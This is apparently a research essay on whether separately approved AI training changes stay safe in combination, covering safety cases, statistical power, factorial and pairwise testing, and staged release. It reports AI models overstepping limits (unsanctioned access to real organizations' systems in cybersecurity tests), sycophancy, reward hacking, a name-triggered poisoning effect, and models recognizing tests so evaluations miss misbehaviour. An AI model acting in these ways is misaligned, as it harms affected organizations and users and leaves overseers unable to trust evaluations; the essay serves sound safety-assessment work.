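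Comparing parameter changes directly hasn't worked well for finding risky pairs, although it takes little compute. Cao and colleagues found that measures such as the angle between task vectors were almost unrelated to how badly a merge failed. Differences in the models' internal representations predicted failure much better. Simple parameter measures also failed to predict the interactions in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

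Springer and colleagues had more success with a score that gives extra weight to parameters on which safe behavior depends. They tested it on seven fine-tuning datasets and two small models. With full fine-tuning, it separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm, but it missed one selection of ordinary instructions. It was unreliable with LoRA. They tested single updates to safety-trained models, so it is unclear whether the score would identify two updates that are dangerous only together.

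For data, a specific sign is that two sources differ almost only in a feature that marks one of them, such as a name or a template. Clarke and colleagues' experiments without the name provide the best causal evidence for any of these signs, but only for small models.

Developers also have reason to suspect an interaction when a change is large, when training is already close to instability, or when a single reward signal or safeguard is holding back an unwanted behavior. These signs come from the mathematics and from individual cases. Nobody appears to have tested whether they predict which changes to a full training pipeline will combine badly. Two changes that show none of these signs could still interact.

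## What does approving each change separately assume?

Approving changes one at a time justifies confidence in the combined model only if several assumptions hold, including that the effects of the changes add up. Most large developers also test the finished model, which makes many of these assumptions unnecessary. But they still depend on separate assessment when they reuse evidence from an earlier model, release small updates between full evaluations, or have no tests that cover a behavior.

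### Safety cases and change impact analysis

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree with a broad claim at the top, such as that a vehicle is safe on a certain factory floor. Narrower claims support it, and test results, proofs and assumptions support those. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, also record "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. A defeater may show that the claim is false, or only that the evidence is too weak, for example because the tests covered too few situations. An untested interaction is a defeater of the second kind, because the test results for two changes can both be correct and still not support a claim about the combination.

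Change impact analysis identifies which claims and evidence in a safety case a change invalidates. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, proposed a way to automate much of this work. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when its camera system detects an obstacle. One claim in the safety case is that false alarms are a nuisance and not a danger. This assumes that anything following the vehicle stays far enough behind to stop in time.

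Cheng and colleagues write the assumption as a logical formula and tag its parts with terms such as "rear-agent", "braking distance" and "false positive". If the factory later brings in heavier vehicles that take longer to stop, an engineer can search for "braking distance" and have software check whether all the evidence with that tag still holds.

If all the evidence is still valid, the engineer only has to update the stored numbers. If some of it fails, the team tries to restore it, perhaps by collecting more data. If the system now does a different task, people may have to rebuild the argument itself. An interaction that nobody thought of is a gap in the argument. Cheng and colleagues add in a footnote that the argument may have gaps, so it can be worth repeating some tests even when the search finds nothing wrong.

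Later work extends the idea to products that come in many versions. Software with n optional features has up to 2ⁿ versions, just as n training changes allow 2ⁿ pipelines. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) label the parts of a design with the features they belong to and build a single safety case that covers every version. When a feature changes, their analysis identifies which versions need new evidence. They demonstrate the method on a line of medical devices. Methods for advanced AI are less developed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases for such models but calls for more research on when and how developers should update the cases after deployment.

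### Six premises

Separate assessment can also be written as an argument. Suppose a developer has set a limit on how often a model may fail. The margin is the gap between that limit and the baseline's failure rate. The argument then has six premises:

1. The baseline was safe, with a known margin.
2. The developer tested each change against that baseline.
3. Each change raised the failure rate by less than a set amount.
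4. The effects of the changes add.
5. Their sum stays within the margin.
6. The tests cover the relevant behavior.

If all six are true, the combined model is safe in the sense the developer cares about. The evidence for them varies widely.

Developers have been wrong about whether the baseline was safe. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, it restored a version of GPT-4o that was also sycophantic. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems during a cybersecurity test in January. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the incident (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk from its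 models in February 2026 from "very low" to "low" after finding that gap in its filters. A missing filter isn't a training change, but anyone who had used February as a safe baseline would have underestimated the risk.

Testing each change against the same baseline is hard because teams alter the pipeline as they merge their work. A result from one pipeline may not hold in another, as with the precision fix that had almost no effect in the full ScaleRL recipe. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that even two models with identical answers can respond differently to the same update.

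A test shows that an effect is below a set limit only if it rules out larger effects. A finding of "no significant effect" is much weaker, because a small test can miss even a doubling of the failure rate.

The premise that effects add has both the best supporting evidence and the most striking counterexamples. Improvements in loss mostly add up, and additive predictions work well when researchers remove small random parts of the training data. But in Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, the German number lists had no visible effect until the researchers added clean ones, and their more realistic reward-hacking experiment showed a smaller effect of the same kind. The argument needs slightly less than strict additivity, because redundant harms only make the combined model safer than predicted. But it fails if changes reinforce each other, and nobody appears to have measured how common such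 reinforcement is for harmful behavior in a full-scale pipeline.

Checking whether the sum stays within the margin takes only arithmetic, but someone has to do it, using a fixed baseline. Finally, tests may not cover the relevant behavior, as with sycophancy at OpenAI, or the context that triggers it, as with the GPT-4o models trained partly on insecure code.

### Twenty changes and a one-point margin

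Suppose the baseline fails on 1% of prompts and the limit is 2%, which leaves a margin of 1 percentage point. The developer approves 20 changes after showing only that each raises the failure rate by less than 0.1 points. Even if the effects simply add, the changes together could raise the rate by almost 2 points, nearly twice the margin. To keep the total within 1 point, the limit per change would have to be 0.05 points.

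Twenty changes also form 190 pairs. If each pair added an interaction of 0.01 points, together they would add another 1.9 points, and the failure rate could reach almost 4.9%. For an interaction that small to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the developer would need to test each of the four models in the interaction formula on about 15 million prompts.

This is close to the worst case. A real set of 20 changes would probably do better, because an effect below 0.1 points may well be zero or negative. If the true effects were scattered randomly around zero with a typical size of 0.05 points, their sum would typically be about 0.2 points. Random interactions with a typical size of 0.01 points would contribute about 0.14 points. The main risk to the margin comes from effects that lean in the same direction, which may happen if the changes have the same purpose. For example,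 several changes that make a model more pleasant to talk to could each make it slightly more sycophantic.

Even for a single change, the developer needs about 54,000 prompts per model to show with 95% confidence that the change adds less than 0.1 percentage points to a 1% failure rate, if the two models' measured rates turn out equal. Showing that it adds less than 0.05 points takes four times as many.

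The developer could add up the measured effects instead of the limits, but all 20 comparisons use the same measurement of the baseline. With 54,000 prompts, that measurement has a standard error of about 0.04 points. If it's too high by that much, all 20 measured effects are too low by the same amount, and their sum is too low by 0.86 points, nearly the whole margin. The developer therefore has to measure the baseline much more precisely than any one change.

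### Modules and shared weights

Change impact analysis saves work when a change can affect only part of a system. A software module's interface specifies which outputs it must give for which inputs, and the rest of the program relies only on that specification. If an engineer rewrites the module and shows that it still meets the specification, the evidence about the other modules remains valid. This can fail because specifications leave things out. For example, Anthropic exposed a separate bug in its own software by removing a workaround that seemed no longer necessary.

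Training changes have no comparable boundary. Datasets and reward signals all act by changing the model's weights, and how a training example changes them depends on the values the rest of training has given them. If a developer tagged the German number lists the way Cheng and colleagues tag evidence, the obvious tags would be "numbers" and perhaps "Michael". Someone searching for changes that might affect the language of the model's answers would then miss the lists. The safe alternative is to link every behavioral test result to every training change. Any change would then correctly put all of these results in doubt, so the links would save no work.

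The product-line method has the same problem. Murphy and colleagues derive the version of a program without a certain feature by removing the parts labeled with that feature and anything that can't work without them. Nobody can remove a dataset from a trained model this way, because no parameter belongs to that dataset alone. LoRA adapters and lines in a system prompt are closer to modules, because a developer can remove one without changing the rest. But their effects can still interact, because they all influence the same answers.

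A safety case for automated driving makes the contrast clearer because its crash rates are guaranteed to add up to the total. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, start from a limit on how often a vehicle may crash because its perception system misread a scene. They divide this "risk budget" among hazardous patterns, such as failing to see an oncoming car before a left turn, and reserve some for crashes that fit no pattern. If two patterns overlap, they define a new one for the overlap. Each crash then belongs to exactly one category, so the total rate is the sum of the rates by category, whatever caused the crashes.

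A developer can't divide failures among training changes in this way. When a model trained with 20 changes flatters a user, the answer comes from parameters that all 20 changes helped to set, so there is no separate category of "failures due to change 7". Additivity across changes is an empirical assumption that may be false, unlike additivity across types of failure, which follows from the definitions.

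Salay and colleagues also expect developers to retrain the perception network often. The structure of their argument stays the same after retraining because it depends on the task, not on the particular network. Only the lowest-level claims, about how often the network makes each kind of mistake, need new measurements, which come from the retrained network as a whole. Dependency tracing limits which parts of the vehicle's safety case need attention, but developers still evaluate all changes to the network together each time.

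### Testing the finished model

Developers can fairly reply that they also evaluate the final model before releasing it, so they use the separate assessments only to choose changes and need not rely on them to argue that the model is safe. For example, OpenAI tested the finished GPT-4o update, and Anthropic publishes a system card with test results for each model it releases.

I think this reply is largely right. A measurement of the final model includes every separate effect and every interaction, so the developer doesn't have to assume anything about the baseline or how effects combine. It also takes far fewer prompts. If the final model fails on 1% of prompts, about 600 prompts are enough to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 2%. Showing that a single change adds less than 0.1 percentage points took about 54,000 prompts per model.

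The reply doesn't remove the need for tests that cover the relevant behavior. When no test measures a behavior, developers are often confident that it's absent only because nothing in the update seemed likely to cause it. They are then still assessing each change separately, but by judgment instead of experiment.

Tests of Claude Mythos 5 show how much the test setting can matter. The UK AI Security Institute gave the model a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Although a rate this high is not hard to detect, only a test in a similar setting could have revealed it.

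Tests can also stop being informative as models improve. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer capture increases in capability. Anthropic was therefore less confident in its assessment of the unreleased Model 2 than in its earlier assessments.

### Evidence reused from earlier models

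Developers also carry evidence over from one model to the next. The clearest example is a pilot report in which Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. Most of the evidence concerned Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic designed the report so that it could also cover later models. It included what is in effect a change impact analysis for a language model, a list of 13 claims that the conclusion depends on, each with an example of something that would cast doubt on it. For instance, training a new model on at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes would cast doubt on the claim that progress is gradual.

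Under these conditions, Anthropic concluded that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, partly because the latter two seemed more aware of being tested. Opus 4.1 qualified after a lighter audit than Opus 4 had received. Anthropic considered this sufficient because it expected the way it had built the model to leave behavior largely the same. It therefore decided how much to test the finished model based on a judgment about the changes. Anthropic also warns that alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", which is a good reason to run at least the lighter audit.

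In 2026, Anthropic still cited experience with earlier models as evidence in its February *Risk Report* (2026), its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, and its August *Risk Report* (2026). The August report considers whether Mythos 5 or Model 2 might be severely misaligned across many situations without anyone knowing. According to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, one part of the argument is that Anthropic trained its earlier models in similar ways, would probably have noticed such misalignment in them, and did not notice any.

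That inference requires all the differences between the old and new pipelines to have little combined effect on misalignment. Someone who accepts it because each difference looks small assumes that the effects roughly add. Anthropic offers three other lines of evidence, including an alignment assessment of the new models, and lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the report's limitations.

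METR reviewed this part of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards and alignment training. Their conclusion is hard to reuse for the next model, because limited capability is the property a developer is most likely to change. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess the argument but not examine the underlying evidence.

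By September, Anthropic was citing the August report in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to explain why it rates the risk from misalignment as low. Outside evaluators also reuse evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it knew about earlier models, and ran a small number of its own tests. Evidence from earlier models is useful, but it becomes less informative the more a developer has changed since then.

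### Updates between full evaluations

Anthropic expects to publish a full risk report every three to six months and a system card with each new model. Between these, a change gets a new assessment if it counts as large enough to require one. According to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic must discuss the effect on its previous risk report if a new model is "significantly more capable". This rule would not cover an update like OpenAI's in April 2025, where the problem was a change in behavior rather than a jump in capability. Anthropic would have to catch that kind of change with the tests for the system card.

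The 2025 pilot report went further and expected nearly every new model to need a new audit. It made an exception for a small "patch", a further fine-tuning run on an evaluated model, if the run uses less than 5% of that model's fine-tuning compute and Anthropic doesn't expect it to change the model's alignment. The exception is sensible for a single patch, but twenty patches just under the limit would use almost as much compute as the original fine-tuning. It's unclear whether "evaluated" means that the exact starting model has been audited. If it does, a second patch wouldn't qualify, because the model produced by the first patch wouldn't have been audited.

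Compute is also a poor guide to how much an update can change a model. Guo and colleagues removed most of some models' refusals by training on 100 harmless examples, which surely took a tiny fraction of the compute used to fine-tune a commercial model. The exception therefore depends mostly on Anthropic's expectation that the patch won't affect alignment, and this expectation is a separate assessment. Measuring even a few important behaviors in the patched model would be more convincing.

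### When AI agents propose the changes

AI systems now do much of the work of changing AI systems. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. Much of that code presumably has nothing to do with training, so we can't infer from this how many training changes come from AI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers also use Model 2 to generate training data.

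It is uncertain how much all this speeds up research. Anthropic wrote in August that its research was significantly faster but had not yet doubled in speed, which is its threshold for concern. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

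More proposals make separate assessment harder, even if each one is as good as before. Going from 20 changes to 200 raises the number of pairs from 190 to 19,900. To keep the sum of the separate effects within the same 1-point margin, the limit on each change would have to fall to 0.005 points, and each test would need about 21 million prompts per model.

Agents also make many attempts, so more bad changes pass by luck. Suppose an agent proposes 700 changes, as many as the autoresearch agent tried, and each truly raises the failure rate by 0.1 points. A test with 95% confidence wrongly passes about 5% of them, so about 35 changes pass and together add 3.5 points. If a person proposed 20 such changes, about one would pass. The problem could be worse if the agent can see the test results and is trying to get its changes approved, because it may find changes that improve the score without improving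 the behavior.

Many copies of one model may also tend to make the same mistake, where twenty engineers would make different ones, so the effects of their changes are more likely to be in the same direction. If the model that generates training data shares a base with the model that learns from it, the data can carry traits that nobody would notice by reading it. Change impact analysis is also difficult when an agent has produced hundreds of changes in a few days, because someone has to understand what each change could affect.

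Agents could help with the checking, for example by tracing dependencies or writing new tests. But each combination that someone wants to examine still requires training a model. Testing the final model takes the same amount of work however many changes went into it, so the case for relying on joint evaluation gets stronger as the number of proposals grows.

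## How can a safety argument cover combinations?

The most practical way to cover combinations is to base the safety claim on tests of the finished model. Tests of individual changes help the developer decide what to look for in those tests and diagnose any failures. Measuring the interactions directly would be more informative, but it usually takes too much compute.

### The cost of measuring interactions

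Twenty on/off changes form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations overall, too many to train a model for each. Testing even one pair can take a lot of compute, because an interaction is harder to measure than the effect of a single change.

Suppose a developer splits N training runs evenly among the four pipelines in the interaction formula, and repeat runs of the same pipeline have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of change A is its average effect with and without change B. To estimate it, the developer compares the N/2 runs that include A with the N/2 that don't. Its standard error is

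√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages of N/4 runs each, so its standard error is twice as large:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

An interaction as large as the main effect needs 4 times as many runs to detect equally reliably, and one half as large needs 16 times as many. Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives these figures and the consequences of ignoring them. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When such an interaction reaches statistical significance, its estimated size is on average more than three times its true size.

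An add-one test uses only two of the four pipelines. With N/4 runs in each, its standard error is 2√2σ/√N, so an interaction the same size as the add-one effect takes only twice as many runs to detect. But a developer who wanted only the add-one effect would put all N runs into those two pipelines, and the interaction would again take four times as many runs.

If run-to-run noise in prediction error is as low as Sengupta measured, 16 training runs would give an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.01 nats. Detecting interactions in failure rates could take many more runs. Suppose that repeat runs of a pipeline fail on about 1% of prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points between runs. Testing each model on 10,000 prompts adds a sampling error of 0.1 points, so the total standard deviation, σ, is about 0.22 points. An 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 points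 then takes about 157 training runs. Unlimited test prompts would reduce this only to about 125, because the differences between runs would remain.

Developers have several cheaper options, which answer different questions:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Cost for 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint evaluation | How often the finished model fails in the tested settings | Untested behaviors, very rare failures | Test prompts, but no extra training |
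| Fractional factorial on small models | Which changes interact, and by how much | Effects that appear only in large models | At least 211 small runs to estimate every pair |
| Testing all pairs | Large failures that a pair triggers | Small effects, many three-way interactions | 8 runs |
| Safety margin | Whether the predicted total leaves room for error | Interactions larger than the margin | Fewer or smaller changes per release |
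| Smaller batches | Which group of changes came before a failure | Which changes in earlier groups contributed | One training run and evaluation per batch |
| Leave-one-out runs | Which changes a known failure depends on | Causes that can replace one another | Up to 20 extra runs |
| Staged release | Failures in real use | Harm that nobody notices or can undo | Delay, and some exposed users |

### Joint evaluation and rare failures

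Evaluating all the changes together includes every interaction without estimating any of them, but it gives weak evidence about rare failures. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same "rule of 3" for side effects that don't occur in a drug trial. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 0.1%.

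A failure rate of 0.1% may be far too high for a widely used model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, that rate means a million failures daily. The test trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Asking 100 questions 30 times each produces 3,000 answers but covers only 100 questions.

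*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* proposes extrapolating from a small test set. The researchers estimate the probability that each query produces the bad behavior, then measure how this probability grows from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1%. They can use 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst one in 100,000 is to produce the behavior. But the forecasts are sensitive to the choice of test set. If the behavior depends on a name that appears in none of the queries, the trend is unlikely to reveal it.

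A developer can also search deliberately for prompts that make the model fail, which can find a rare failure much faster than random testing. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure doesn't show how probable it is. Finding one may be enough to stop the release if the harm is so serious that a single case is unacceptable. If the safety argument instead sets a limit on the failure rate, the developer also needs to know how often users will trigger the failure.

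### Factorial tests on small models

A fractional factorial experiment can measure interactions before the developer pays for a full-scale run. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a simple one on four optional components of an AI agent. The researchers ran 8 of the 16 combinations, chosen so that no main effect was mixed with a pairwise interaction, though the pairwise interactions were still mixed with one another. The main effects suggested that the best combination was not among the eight, so the researchers ran that one as well. It also makes sense for model developers to run the combination they plan to release, because that is the one they most need to know about.

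For 20 changes, a model with all pairwise interactions has 211 unknowns: one average, 20 main effects and 190 interactions. Estimating them separately takes at least 211 runs, not counting repeats. Grouping the changes reduces the number of runs, for example by turning all the data changes on or off together and doing the same with all the reward changes. Five groups would need 16 runs in a design like Sengupta's. The experiment would estimate interactions between groups, though some would be mixed with higher-order effects, and it would not separate the effects of changes within a group.

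A safety argument needs an upper limit on the interactions, and a finding of "no significant interaction" doesn't provide one. Sengupta's analysis comes closer. Its largest pairwise result was 0.0122 nats, or about 0.017 with the error margin added, which is below the experiment's practical bound of 0.02. But Sengupta's measure is half of what the interaction formula gives, so the upper limit on the formula's scale is about 0.034 nats, which would exceed a bound of 0.02. A developer therefore has to set the bound on the same scale as the safety limit, preferably before seeing the results. Aliasing also adds uncertainty, because a three-way interaction could cancel part of a pairwise one.

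### Testing all pairs

Software testers have a similar problem with programs that have many settings. They often choose a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give a formula for the smallest number of tests needed when each setting is either on or off, which is eight for 20 changes.

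Eight runs are enough to test every pair among up to 35 changes with both off, both on, and each on without the other. The first run is the baseline, with every change off. Each change is on in four of the other seven runs, and no two changes have the same four. Any two sets of four runs out of seven overlap, so at least one run has both changes on. Because the two sets differ, there is also a run with each change but not the other. The limit is 35 because there are 35 ways to choose four runs out of seven.

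Records of software faults support testing pairs. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pattern the interaction rule. In *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, NIST warns that testing pairs alone is not enough and recommends testing combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance.

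Only 109 of the 342 recalls had enough information to count the conditions, and simple faults may be easier to document, so these records may overrepresent them. Pairwise tests also did worse on some kinds of software. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of planning software on a NASA spacecraft in which tests of all pairs found more than 80% of two types of planning bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

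There are stronger reasons to doubt that the rule transfers to training. A software fault often causes a failure every time its conditions hold, so one test can reveal it. A training interaction may raise a failure rate by half a percentage point, which could be less than the difference between two runs of the same pipeline. In the eight-run design, about 11 of the 20 changes are on in each run after the baseline, so the other active changes could hide a pair's effect or produce a similar one. Eight results are also too few to estimate the 190 pairwise interactions separately.

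Kuhn and colleagues limit their claim to software whose variables take few distinct values and whose behavior doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Learning rates and data shares vary continuously, and the order of training stages can matter. There also seems to be no comparable record of how many training changes it takes to cause a failure. In deep learning, testers have mostly used combinatorial testing to generate varied inputs. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that this work aims for diversity and coverage and doesn't predict how interactions affect a model's behavior.

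Testing all pairs is still a way to look for large failures with few runs. If one change added Clarke and colleagues' poisoned number lists and another added the clean ones, at least one of the eight runs would contain both. A jump from 0% to 72% would be easy to notice, provided that the test prompts mentioned Michael and no other change suppressed the effect. The method suits ordinary product code even better. Ten tests can cover every pair of settings for up to 126 feature flags, by Lawrence and colleagues' formula, and that is about twice as many flags as the Codex team removed.

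### Margins and smaller batches

A safety margin sets aside part of the allowed failure rate for interactions that nobody has measured. If the baseline has a 1% failure rate and the limit is 2%, changes can add one percentage point in total. If the developer reserves half of that point for interactions, 20 changes have to share the other half, so each may add at most 0.025 points instead of 0.05. Showing that a change stays within this smaller limit takes four times as many test prompts.

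It's hard to know how large the reserve should be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the prediction from separate gains was too high by a factor of 1.3 or 2.7, depending on how the researchers measured the combined gain. A developer could multiply predicted harm by a similar factor, but this wouldn't help with the German number lists, where the predicted rate was zero and would stay zero. Performance results therefore can't justify a general reserve for behavior.

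The developer's own releases would be a better source for the margin. Before each joint evaluation, the developer could write down the failure rate that the separate tests predict, and afterwards record how far off the prediction was. If 20 releases are alike in the relevant ways, the last one has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest error. A margin as large as the worst of the 19 earlier errors would therefore be enough about 95% of the time. A release with a new kind of training would not be like the others, so its margin would need a separate justification.

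Smaller batches reduce the need for a margin because the developer tests combinations more often. In the earlier example of three reward signals with a soft threshold, suppose the developer adds the signals one at a time in order of size and tests after each. The flattery rates would be 0.25%, 7.6% and 62%, so the developer would have the second result as a warning before adding the third signal. With a hard threshold there would be no warning, and the third signal would appear to be the only cause of the flattery.

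Dividing 20 changes into four batches of five leaves 40 pairs within batches and 150 pairs across them. If each batch is tested on top of the earlier ones, the tests cover every pair by the end, and when a new failure appears, the developer can examine the five most recent changes first. This takes four training runs and four evaluations instead of one of each. The developer has to check every result against the original limit, because small increases could accumulate if each batch were compared only with the previous one.

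### Finding the cause of a failure

A developer can stop a release without knowing why the model failed, but needs to find the cause to keep the useful changes. The obvious method is leave-one-out runs, which each revert one change, so 20 changes take up to 20 runs. If a single change caused the failure, repeatedly reverting half of the remaining candidates finds it in about five runs.

Halving works less well when two changes cause a failure only together. If the developer splits 20 changes at random into two groups of ten, there is a 53% chance that the two responsible changes end up in different groups, in which case neither group causes the failure on its own. Leave-one-out runs would identify both changes, because removing either one stops the failure. They would miss two changes that can each cause the failure alone, since removing one leaves the other in place. To find those, the developer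 needs to run add-one tests or remove several changes together.

This search is practical for lines in a prompt, as in Anthropic's investigation of Claude Code, but much less so when each test requires training a model. Testing on small models can help if they show the same failure. A log of which changes were active in each session also makes it easier to separate overlapping problems like those in Claude Code.

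### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives a new model to a small share of users and watches for problems before expanding access. This can reveal failures that are too rare to appear in a test set. If a service handles a billion queries a day and sends 1% of them to the new model, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries will happen about 100 times a day. Because the failures affect real users, the method is suitable only when a limited number of failures would be tolerable.

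Somebody also has to notice the failures. OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on only a small number of users, but the A/B test didn't measure sycophancy. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people only if OpenAI had looked for the problem.

Anthropic has since promised to gradually roll out any Claude Code change that could make the model less capable, with "soak periods" during which it watches the change before releasing it more widely. Rollback works well for a problem like this, where the main harm is bad code that users can fix. It can't undo an attack on another company's computers or recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

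### Cumulative impact in FDA guidance

At least one regulator asks about combined effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize a plan for future changes to an AI medical device, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each change in the plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends comparing the unmodified device to versions with one modification each, which is an add-one test. It also asks manufacturers to discuss how one modification affects another and to describe the "cumulative impact of implementing all modifications".

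The guidance recommends testing the entire device after each modification and "in aggregate", where applicable. These tests should compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original would reveal gradual changes that add up across versions, which can go unnoticed if each version is compared only with the one before it.

These are recommendations, because the FDA specifies that "should" in its guidance doesn't mean "required". The current version dates from August 2025. Jha writes in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that it still covers the combined effect of all modifications, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes it as nonbinding. A manufacturer could probably satisfy the item on interactions with a written discussion and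 no factorial experiment, so the aggregate test is more useful.

### A revised argument

A developer who wants to avoid assuming that effects add could argue as follows:

1. The developer tested the exact model it will release, with the same system prompt, tools and safeguards.
2. In every test setting, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is below the safety limit.
3. The settings cover the important behaviors and the contexts that the changes could affect.
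4. The model behaves in the tests as it will in real use.
5. Monitoring will reveal any remaining failures early enough to reverse the release before they cause serious harm.

None of these premises depends on how the separate effects combine. If two changes reinforce each other and the tests cover the affected behavior, the second premise fails and the developer doesn't release the model. Any later change to the weights, prompt or tools makes the first premise false, so even a small patch needs some joint testing.

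Separate assessments mainly support the third premise, because they can record which features the test prompts should imitate. With the German number lists, five test prompts from a user named Michael would have a 99.8% chance of revealing the behavior. A test with 3,000 ordinary prompts, where one in a thousand mentions Michael, would miss it about 12% of the time. Knowing how the developer made the dataset therefore helps more here than thousands of extra prompts, even though the dataset passed its own test.

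The warning signs for interactions can also guide the choice of settings. If two changes affect the same reward signal, the developer should test the behavior that this signal controls. The developer should also run extra tests on pairs that interact in small models. Showing that the failure rate in one setting is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials even if the model never fails, so covering 50 settings takes at least 150,000 prompts. These tests don't require any additional training.

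Separate tests also remain useful for rejecting changes that do harm on their own and for diagnosing failures. But passing them would no longer count as evidence that the combined model is safe.

### Objections

Joint evaluation can't measure a behavior that nobody thought to test. This is the most serious weakness of the third premise, and OpenAI's sycophantic update is a clear example. Separate assessment has the same weakness, so this weakness isn't a reason to prefer the old argument. Developers can reduce the problem by letting experienced testers delay a release when something seems wrong, even if they can't yet say what.

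Models may also recognize tests and behave better in them, which would make the fourth premise false. More trials don't help, because 3,000 good answers from a model that recognizes the test reveal little about its behavior elsewhere. Changes can interact to produce this problem. Suppose one change makes a model misbehave on 5% of prompts, and another makes it good at recognizing tests. In the add-one tests, the failure rate is 5% with the first change and 0% with the second. The combined model also has a 0% failure rate in testing, but it still misbehaves on 5% of prompts in real use.

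A developer should be suspicious if a harm found while testing one change alone disappears once a second is added. The second change may have fixed the harm or only hidden it. Tests that closely resemble real use can help distinguish these cases, as can comparing failure rates in tests with those in a staged release. Neither method is conclusive if the model can also detect monitoring.

Finally, results from small models may not transfer to large ones. Sengupta warns that the factorial results don't establish how larger models behave, and the precision fix in ScaleRL mattered more for one model than for another. In the revised argument, small models only help to choose tests, so a false alarm wastes some effort, but a missed interaction leaves a gap in the third premise. The gap could be large for advanced skills. If a small model can't carry out a long cyberattack, its rate of unauthorized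 attacks will be zero with any combination of changes, so the measured interaction will also be zero.
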